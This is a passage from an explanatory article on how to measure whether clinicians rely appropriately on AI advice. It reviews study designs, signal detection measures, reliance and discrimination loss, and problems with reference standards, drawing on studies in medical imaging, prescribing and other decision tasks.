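The agreement figures combine images on which the model was accurate with images on which it was far off. The person whose agreement rose from 49% to 98% may have become better at recognising good predictions, or may have started accepting nearly all of them. Because the model was so much more accurate than the participants, either change would reduce the error. The appropriate-reliance score is meant to take the quality of the advice into account.

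### Was the model closer than the clinician?

A prediction of "admit" is either right or wrong, but an estimate of 32 weeks for a 30-week fetus can only be classed that way by setting a cut-off. Nicolson and colleagues avoid choosing one by comparing the model's estimate with the clinician's own unaided estimate. The clinician should have moved towards the model's estimate if it was closer to the truth than her own, and ignored it otherwise.

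Let y be the true age, h₁ the clinician's unaided estimate, h₂ her later estimate and m the model's estimate. She relied on the model if her later estimate was closer to the model's than her unaided one was (|h₂ − m| < |h₁ − m|). Reliance was warranted if the model's estimate was closer to the true age than her unaided one was (|m − y| < |h₁ − y|). Her reliance was appropriate if both inequalities hold or neither does. She over-relied if she relied on the model when it was not warranted, and under-relied if she did not rely on it when it was.

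Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a sonographer estimates 27 weeks and the model estimates 32. The model's estimate is closer, so she should move hers towards it. If she changes her estimate to 28, her reliance is appropriate.

The definition depends on the direction in which an estimate moves, not where it ends, so it can produce odd results. If the same sonographer had moved to 36 weeks, she would still be closer to the model than before, so her reliance would count as appropriate even though her error had doubled. If she had started at 29 weeks and moved to 30, she would have reached the right answer, but this would count as over-reliance because her first estimate was closer to the truth than the model's. Nicolson and colleagues state explicitly that the score does not measure whether an estimate improved.

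Even a tiny movement towards the model counts as reliance. Because the estimates came from different days, some of these movements were probably ordinary variation.

A more serious difficulty is that the score can rise simply because people become more willing to follow a good model. Someone who always moved towards the model would score the percentage of images on which the model was closer to the truth than they were. The model's average error was 9.4 days and the participants' was 23.5 days, so that percentage could well be above 69%. The rise from 65.8% to 69.2% would therefore be weak evidence of better judgement even if it were statistically significant. In the third stage, participants under-relied about twice as often as they over-relied, so being more willing to follow the model in general could have improved the score considerably.

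### Practice or explanation?

Everyone in the study saw the explanations last. They had already judged the images twice, the second time with the model's predictions. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare the result with a growth chart, so estimating age by eye was new to them and they may have improved with practice. They could have learned from the predictions what a 20-week head looks like, even though nobody told them the true ages. They may also have remembered some predictions or become bored.

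Practice is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in the second stage, when clinicians saw the model's prediction, because the average error fell by 7.8 days and their estimates moved towards the model's. But practice could easily explain the further fall of 1.4 days when explanations were added. Practice may even have reduced the error by more than that, with the explanations cancelling some of the gain.

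The sample is too small to determine the size of the change. Nicolson and colleagues published each participant's change in error, and six improved while four got worse. Comparing each person with themselves gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study shows only that any average effect of explanations on these ten people was probably much smaller than the effect of the prediction, not that explanations were useless.

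Other staged studies have found a similar pattern. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) analysed the ECG readers' accuracy in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, with heatmaps as the explanation.

| Accuracy | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
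|---|---|---|---|
| ECG readers, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| ECG readers, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The gains after the explanation were not statistically significant in either study. An extra look at the case could have produced gains of this size.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a larger gain. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added, a statistically significant increase. As with the sonographers, individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Some of that variation would occur by chance even if the explanations affected everyone equally.

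Confidence and trust are poor substitutes for these results, because explanations that merely persuaded clinicians would raise both. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a study that took 116 clinicians through the same three stages. According to the published version, their trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses both rose when explanations accompanied the predictions.

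### Explanations that make errors convincing

The ECG study's results can be split by whether the advice was correct. In the group that gave a diagnosis first, Cabitza and colleagues found that RAIR rose and RSR fell after the explanation, so the explanation persuaded readers to give up more of their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Their average accuracy still rose slightly.

Readers seem to have been poor at judging the explanations. They rated wrong or irrelevant explanations only slightly lower than correct ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Readers who rated the explanations more highly changed more diagnoses from wrong to right (a correlation of 0.52). They also tended to change more from right to wrong (0.39), though this correlation was not statistically significant. These correlations compare different readers, so they do not prove that a well-written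 explanation caused anyone to switch. Each reader also had an extra opportunity to adopt the AI's answer, and a few might have done so without any explanation.

The same paper includes a study of knee MRI scans in which heatmaps appear to have reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twelve radiologists read 240 scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When they answered first and then saw the advice alone, their final accuracy was 84% to 85%, depending on expertise. When a heatmap came with the advice, accuracy was 80% among subspecialists and 73% among the others, slightly below each group's unaided accuracy. The radiologists also accepted significantly more wrong advice when it came with a heatmap.

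But the heatmaps accompanied a different set of scans, which may have been harder. When the radiologists saw the advice from the start, those with heatmaps did very slightly better than those without. Across both arrangements, explanations had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The result is a reason to test heatmaps before using them, but it doesn't prove that they mislead radiologists in general.

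In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to expose errors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, and randomly assigned about half to see heatmaps with the model's predictions. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. For these predictions, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

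| Change from baseline accuracy of 73% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better on both kinds of prediction, so there is no sign that the heatmaps made errors more persuasive. They did not clearly protect clinicians from errors either. With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased predictions.

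To use such a heatmap, a clinician must notice that it highlights bone, realise that bone density can reveal a patient's age, and conclude that the model is using age as a shortcut. Someone who takes the heatmap as a rough sign that the model "looked at the X-ray" won't reach that conclusion. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, attributes the problem to the need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

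Plain-language explanations are easier to read, which can make their errors more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, every type of explanation improved the public's accuracy, largely because people deferred to the AI.

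Example-based explanations can also mislead. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no improvement in reliance when people saw feature scores, examples or both. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

### Testing whether the effect depends on the advice

An evaluator who suspects persuasion can test whether the explanation changes acceptance by the same amount for correct and wrong advice. Statistically, this tests the interaction between the explanation and the correctness of the advice.

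The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* includes such a test. Its 240 participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers. They judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see a written explanation from the language model that had produced the advice. Separately, they assigned half to see what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone.

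| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without written explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| With written explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Without separate conclusions | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| With separate conclusions | 74.7% | 64.2% |

The separate conclusions were clearly persuasive, significantly increasing acceptance of both correct and wrong advice. They were especially persuasive when the photographs and specifications agreed. Showing this agreement raised acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the two agreed.

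The written explanations are harder to classify. They made final judgements about three points more accurate, but there was no clear evidence that people had become better at spotting errors. Explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct advice but not of wrong advice. This pattern resembles the first row of the table of outcomes, but it does not show that the two effects differ, and the direct test found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.4). Each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the study also can't exclude a modest improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

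This test is impossible when there is no agreed correct answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged some patients without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses plus feature scores.

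Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion had little effect on how far doses differed from the unaided average. Fluid doses differed by 90 ml an hour with the suggestion alone and 85 ml an hour with the explanation added. For the other drug, the difference was the same with and without the explanation. But the researchers counted differences in either direction, and nobody knows which doses were best, so the result does not show whether the doctors used the AI's suggestions well.

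Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors who called the explanations useful did not choose doses any closer to the AI's. This need not conflict with Nicolson and colleagues' finding that sonographers appeared to know whether the explanations had helped them. The sonographers' ratings tracked their accuracy, whereas the intensive care doctors' ratings were compared with how closely they followed the AI. A doctor could find an explanation useful because it gave her a reason to reject the suggested dose. Several doctors commented that the features the AI had listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

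### When to randomise explanations between groups

The staged design is best for finding out how individual clinicians respond. It can show whose agreement rises sharply, who loses interest, and whether they changed their minds because of the prediction or only later. It is less suited to proving that an explanation caused a small average improvement, because clinicians always get an extra look at the case along with the explanation.

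To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers should randomise explanations between groups. This is especially important if clinicians are still learning the task or if the expected benefit is small. It also matters when the real system will show the prediction and explanation together, because clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the explanation may stick to it.

Nagendran and colleagues gave each clinician explanations on some cases but not others. This requires fewer people than using separate groups, but what a clinician learns from one case can affect her decision on the next. A doctor who has seen an explanation that bases a dose on an implausible feature may distrust the AI's next suggestion, even if it comes without an explanation. Giving explanations to one group of clinicians and not to another avoids this problem.

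The two designs can be combined. Every clinician records one decision alone and another after seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers then randomly assign half to see the explanation and half to look at the case again without it, and everyone decides a third time. The difference between the two groups' changes from the second decision to the third is the effect of the explanation. The researchers can also see how each clinician's decision changed at each step.

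A further group could receive a faulty explanation, to test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or only to the presence of one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to make one. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone and then with the AI's suggested dose. At the third step, in ten cases, they saw an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions without telling them. If clinicians move towards correct advice just as often with a shuffled explanation as with a genuine one, they are not using the patient information in the explanation.

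This requires many decisions on wrong advice. If an explanation reduced acceptance of errors from 50% to 40%, a trial would need about 390 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if every decision were independent. Showing that the explanation changes acceptance of wrong advice differently from acceptance of correct advice would take more decisions. A study with ten participants could not collect nearly that many unless each of them saw dozens of errors.

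## Willingness to follow advice and ability to judge it

Explanations can change how readily clinicians follow advice, how well they judge it, or both. Clinicians also differ in both respects. A doctor may often switch to the software's answer because she gives way easily or because she recognises when the software is right. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure willingness and ability separately.

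### Hits, false alarms and a threshold

The theory applies to anyone who must decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there, such as a radar operator watching for aircraft. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the standard model, in which the operator reports an aircraft whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Her report is a hit if the aircraft is there and a false alarm if it isn't. Lowering her threshold gives her more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs better evidence or more skill at interpreting it.

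Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. When the theory is applied to advice, accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Suppose a doctor plans to discharge a patient and the software advises admission. She reviews the case, judges how convincing the advice is, and switches if that exceeds her threshold. Correct advice tends to seem more convincing than wrong advice, but not always.

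*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that correct advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes, in standard deviations. It measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It measures willingness to follow. (In the earlier formula for the agreement rate, c stood for something else.) If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

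d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the clinician accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. If c is negative, she tends to accept advice, and if c is positive, she tends to reject it.

Four hypothetical clinicians each disagree with the software on 100 yes/no decisions. The software is right in 80 of each clinician's 100 cases.

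| Clinician | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Switches | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 70 | 84 |
| Good judge, reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Good judge, willing | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 88 | 88 |
| No judge, willing | 84% | 84% | 0 | −1 | 84 | 70 |

The last two clinicians switch about equally often, but only one of them can judge advice. The reluctant clinician judges advice as well as the first and third, but makes the fewest right decisions because she rarely acts on her judgement. She would have made more right decisions (80) if she had followed the software every time.

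These calculations should include only cases in which the clinician and the software initially disagreed. In the earlier example, the clinician who never saw the advice matched 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice. Her d′ over all cases would be 2.6, even though she had not judged any advice.

Small samples can also make d′ infinite. This happens, for example, when a clinician rejects all five wrong recommendations and so has a false-alarm rate of zero. The usual remedy, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, which turns 0 out of 5 into 8%. That paper treats errors as the signal, so a hit there is a caught error. Reversing the labels changes the sign of c but not d′.

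### What 34% and 80% imply

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four were medical: two on skin cancer, and two in which expert and less experienced endoscopists classified growths in colonoscopy videos. The others covered fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. Overall, the AI was right 77% of the time.

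When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right. They kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so they accepted wrong advice 20% of the time. Entering 34% and 20% into the formulas gives

d′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43

c = −½ (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

So people were reluctant to follow the AI and only slightly able to tell when they should. Much of the 80% came from rejecting advice in general, so that figure alone makes their judgement look better than it was.

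For yes/no decisions, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. The physicians using CORA therefore had a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of almost exactly 0, so they were somewhat better judges of advice and neither reluctant nor eager to take it. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had a c of about 1.2. Their d′ was slightly below zero, but the rule that counted middling ratings as wrong may explain that.

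The AI and the person disagreed in 340 of every 1,000 cases. The AI was right in 210 of these (21% of all cases) and wrong in 130 (13%). The table compares ways of settling these disagreements, treating every task as a yes/no decision.

| How people settle the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (of 210) | Right when the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 0 | 130 | 130 |
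| As they did in the studies | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Always follow the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Use the best threshold for a d′ of 0.43 | 191 | 24 | 215 |

The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If that share is q and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − q) / q] / d′

Here q is 62%, so the best c is about −1.1, far from the actual 0.63. People using the best c would accept 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would get only five more decisions right per 1,000 than people who always followed the AI. Because participants had so little ability to judge the advice, their best option was to follow nearly all of it.

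These are averages over very different tasks. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on news headlines to 87% on hotel reviews, and the best threshold would differ for each task. In four of the datasets, none of them medical, one group worked with AI and another without, so Berger and colleagues inferred how often people switched by comparing the two groups. When everyone in the group without AI had given the same answer as the AI, Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero, which could make people look more reluctant to follow advice than they were.

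Final agreement with the AI was still about 76%. The person and the AI agreed from the start in 660 of 1,000 cases, and the person switched to the AI's answer in only about 97.

### Two independent answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues proposed an alternative to giving people advice, in which a person and the AI each answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers combined answers that people had already given without AI, using every possible pair of people for each case, rather than running a new experiment.

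This procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The gains in the medical datasets ranged from 1.1 points for the less experienced endoscopists to 4.7 points for one group of dermatologists, but the 95% intervals for both figures included zero.

The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Applied to the table above, these rates would give 149 right decisions where the AI was right and 61 where it was wrong, or 210 in total. This is better than the 175 that people achieved with advice, but no better than always following the AI. The procedure also requires a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

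To explain the result, Berger and colleagues compared two formulas. If u is a person's accuracy without advice and p is the AI's accuracy, then

accuracy with advice = u·p + u(1 − p)(1 − F) + (1 − u)p·H

accuracy with a tie-breaker = u·p + u(1 − p)u + (1 − u)p·u

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start. The second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third those where only the AI is. When the two disagree, the outcome depends on how well the person responds to the AI's advice or, if a second person breaks the tie, on how well that second person does the task.

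The formulas assume that a person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The second person's results suggest otherwise, since unrelated errors would have made that person about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. Even so, the model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The AI explained its advice in 16 of these comparisons, but the explanations had no consistent effect on sensitivity or willingness to follow.

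### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Sensitivity and criterion describe behaviour, but they don't measure how much each weakness worsens decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case.

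A person's *reliance level* is the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she follows its advice. The *rational level* is the share in which the ideal decision-maker would follow it. She over-relies if her level is above the rational one and under-relies if it is below. She can also follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which her reliance level doesn't show.

Suppose a doctor and the admission software disagree about 100 patients, and age is the only clue to which of them is right. The software is right 90% of the time for the 60 younger patients and 20% of the time for the 40 frail elderly ones. The ideal decision-maker follows it for all the younger patients and none of the frail ones, so the rational level is 60%. The doctor follows it for 55 younger patients and 25 frail ones, a level of 80%.

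| Decision-maker | Follows software: younger | Follows software: frail | Right decisions expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 62 |
| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 86 |
| Ideal, but forced to follow the software 80 times | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74 |
| The doctor | 55 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 67 |

Without looking at individual cases, the best anyone can do is always follow the software, which gives 62 right decisions. The most that good judgement can add is therefore 24. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of that amount:

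reliance loss = (86 − 74) / 24 = 50%

discrimination loss = (74 − 67) / 24 = 29%

The doctor loses half of the possible gain by following the software too often and another 29% by following it for the wrong patients, which leaves her with 21%. A colleague who follows it for 40 younger and 20 frail patients does so 60% of the time, which is exactly the rational level, and has no reliance loss. But she gets only 58 decisions right, fewer than if she had always followed the software.

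The distinction changes how researchers interpret some experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law-school entrance test with AI advice. They followed the AI more than they should have, and Bansal's team suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations hadn't helped. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have helped little.

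They also reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making clinicians answer first might likewise bring the amount they rely on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

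The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate. If no two cases are alike, a calculation based on the study's own data effectively assumes the ideal decision-maker already knows the answers, which sets the standard too high and exaggerates the loss. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results, then grouped similar cases as a check and reached the same conclusions. They also note that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge either the AI or themselves.

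### An AI that is right 95% of the time

A clinician can fail the usual test for over-reliance by following her best strategy. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a clinician in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Nothing in any case shows which of them is right. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 760 | 40 |
| Clinician wrong | 190 | 10 |

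The clinician gets 950 decisions right if she always follows the AI, 800 if she always keeps her own answer, and 875 if she tosses a coin at each disagreement. If she switched to the AI's answer at the rates Berger and colleagues found, 34% when the advice was correct and 20% when it was wrong, she would get 857 right.

She should follow the AI in every disagreement, because she cannot tell the disagreements apart and in each one the AI is almost five times as likely to be right as she is. If she instead followed it in a random 83% of them, to match the 190 of 230 in which it is right, only about 924 of her decisions would be right.

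Her best strategy is therefore to always follow the AI. By doing so, she accepts all 50 of its errors and gives up a correct answer in 40 of those cases. By the usual test, she has over-relied 40 times and her relative self-reliance is zero, but under Guo and colleagues' definition she hasn't over-relied, because the rational level of reliance is 100%.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that proves correct and rejects advice that proves wrong. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if she follows whichever party she could expect to do better, given what she knew at the time. In the thought experiment, the clinician's reliance is appropriate in every case by the second standard, but inappropriate in 40 cases by the first.

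Fok and Weld argue for the second test. They describe two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. If we judge by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

They also show that people can score perfectly on reliance, when it is graded by outcomes, and still make poor decisions. Suppose two people classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. Both can recognise when the AI is right and accept only its correct advice, so both get a perfect reliance score, but their final accuracy is 82% and 55% respectively.

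Raees and Papangelis take the opposite view. They say that people who follow a more accurate system on every decision may perform better, but are "merely complying with the system" rather than relying on it appropriately. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, the clinician in the thought experiment does not rely appropriately. But nobody in her position could make that distinction, and guessing would harm patients. The definition is therefore a poor basis for criticising her, though it is a reasonable way to measure what a clinician adds to the software.

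People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that carried an 8% risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the risk in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people. Hospital staff who review a case in which a doctor followed wrong advice are likely to have the same difficulty.

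Baron and Hershey note that outcomes can still be useful evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the reviewer doesn't already know it, and can help people estimate the chances in similar cases. A single accepted error is weak evidence of a clinician's strategy. But if the clinician has learned that the software is repeatedly wrong about frail patients, continuing to follow its advice for them is unreasonable by either test.

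The strategy test therefore depends on what the clinician knew. She may have known the AI's general record, its record with similar patients, or the kind of mistake it tends to make. A clinician who follows an AI because its advice sounds confident hasn't used a reasonable strategy, even if the AI happens to be 95% accurate. Her decisions would look the same as those of a colleague who had checked the AI's record at their hospital.

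### When one mistake is worse than the other

Following the more accurate party is best only if all mistakes are equally serious, and often they aren't. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives the example of software that checks pills. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a patient may get the wrong drug if the software misses an error.

Suppose that an unnecessary admission does one unit of harm, and sending home a patient who needs a bed does ten. Suppose also that half of the patients need a bed, and that the clinician and AI from the thought experiment are each as accurate for these patients as for the rest. In 115 of 1,000 cases, the AI will advise discharge and the clinician will favour admission. The AI is right in 95 of them and wrong in 20. Following it in all 115 sends home 20 patients who need a bed, which does 200 units of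 harm. Overruling it in all 115 causes 95 unnecessary admissions, which do 95 units.

She should therefore overrule all these recommendations to discharge, even though 83% of them are correct. Her overall accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%, but the total harm also falls, from 275 units to 170. In general, she should follow advice to discharge only if the chance that it is right exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. She should follow the AI's advice to admit.

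This is a good objection to "always follow", but not to judging the strategy. A reasonable strategy accounts for how serious an error would be, and Guo and colleagues' framework can do this by giving different decisions different payoffs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". By contrast, the usual test counts each abandoned correct answer as one failure, regardless of the consequences for the patient.

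### The duty to check the individual patient

The thought experiment assumes that nothing in the case shows who is right. A real clinician can't know that until she has looked at the case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may still make confident predictions for a patient unlike those it was trained on. A good average record wouldn't protect that patient. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, the EU AI Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's outputs correctly, decide when not to use them and override them when necessary.

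Checking the chart is worthwhile if it can reveal the cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the clinician finds a warning sign, such as a missing blood result, in 20 of the 40 disagreements where the AI is wrong and in 10 of the 190 where it is right. If she overrules the AI in those 30 cases, she gains 20 right decisions and loses 10, which raises the total from 950 to 960. But if the sign appeared in 50 of the 190, overruling the AI each time would reduce the total to 920. Because the AI is right in 190 of the disagreements and wrong in only 40, a sign has to be almost five times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right before overruling it is worthwhile.

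So a clinician can have a duty to check the AI's advice without having to disagree with it. The clinician who uses the first sign well still agrees with the AI 97% of the time. Under the strategy test, she may also have to check before she decides, if checking takes little effort and might reveal a serious error. Dr Costa accepted the advice without opening the chart, so she could not have known whether it contained evidence of an error.

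Checking doesn't always help. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with a highly reliable AI often do worse than the AI would alone. A hospital that expects clinicians to catch errors needs to give them information that reveals those errors. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence is a better guide to when it is right.

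### Losing an independent second opinion

If the clinician always follows the AI, her own judgement no longer affects any decision, and the patient loses a second opinion. In the thought experiment, her unaided answers would differ from the AI's in 230 of 1,000 cases, including 40 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong. Someone could examine these 230 cases more closely, but if she simply adopts the AI's answer, nobody sees which cases they are.

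She may also lose the ability to form a useful opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues are concerned about language models because they are not yet reliable across the many tasks people give them and could weaken the general reasoning needed to evaluate their output. They worry less about people losing a narrow skill by using a very reliable tool, as people have lost speed at mental arithmetic by using calculators. They add that a more capable system's errors may be harder to detect because its output is more convincing.

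Independent answers are valuable, and Berger and colleagues' procedure preserves that independence by having the clinician answer first, without seeing the AI's advice, and having someone else settle any disagreement. Asking her to overrule the AI at random would not work, because she would make more mistakes on today's patients and her disagreements would no longer identify difficult cases.

In the thought experiment, having a second clinician decide the disagreements would be more accurate than following the AI only if that clinician were right in more than 83% of them. Overall accuracy would be 94.4% if the second clinician were right 80% of the time, slightly below the AI's 95%, and 96.7% if they were right 90% of the time. The hospital would need a second opinion on 230 of every 1,000 patients. If the two clinicians tended to make the same mistakes, the benefit would be smaller.

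## When the correct answer is disputed or unknown

The calculations so far require knowing which advice was wrong. In practice, an evaluator has to choose a reference standard, and mistakes in that standard distort the results. Even a fairly good standard can make a careful clinician appear to accept most of the AI's errors.

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 950 right. A clinician accepts 95% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice. The reference standard is wrong in 5% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An evaluator using it would mark about 48 correct recommendations as wrong and two or three wrong ones as correct. Half of the 95 recommendations marked wrong would therefore be right. The clinician accepted nearly all of that half, so she would appear to accept 57.5% of the AI's errors, when the true figure is 20%.

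The distortion grows as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, 84% of its apparent errors are mistakes in the standard, and the same clinician appears to accept 83% of the AI's errors. An evaluation can also understate over-reliance. If the AI and the standard tend to make the same mistakes, the evaluator scores wrong advice as correct and misses that the clinician accepted it.

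### Outcomes, expert panels and past decisions

Treatment can change a patient's outcome, so the outcome is a less objective standard for judging advice than it may seem. Suppose the software advises admission, the doctor agrees, and the patient recovers on the ward without needing oxygen. An evaluator who counts an admission as necessary only if the patient later needed oxygen would score this as an accepted error. But prompt treatment may be why the patient didn't need oxygen, and nobody can observe what would have happened at home.

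Outcomes are a better guide to the correct answer when treatment doesn't alter that answer, such as whether a mole was already malignant when the doctor examined it. But someone has to establish the fact, and doctors rarely biopsy a mole that they and the AI both consider benign, so a cancer that both missed may go undetected for years.

A panel of experts can judge a decision on the information available at the time, but how well this works depends on how far the experts agree. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of whether doctors were right to dismiss medication warnings. The reviewers in those studies agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*,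 report much lower kappas, 0.47 for whether a warning suited the patient and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well. Experts can also agree and be wrong. If an AI recommends a treatment that is better than the customary one, a panel may score the advice as an error and the clinicians who accepted it as over-reliant.

The doctor's actual decision is the easiest standard to use because it is already in the record. In Pavia, however, this standard could have marked sound advice as wrong if a full ward had changed the doctor's decision. The standard also becomes circular once clinicians can see the advice. If a doctor follows wrong advice, that advice is counted as correct, so the AI's measured accuracy equals the agreement rate and the standard never records a clinician accepting an error.

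Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) compared several standards on the same cases in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to decide, for four past patients with sepsis, whether to change fluids and whether to change the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI advice came from a real model trained on past patients' treatments and survival.

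| Patient | AI's advice | Clinician who treated the patient | Majority of senior doctors without AI |
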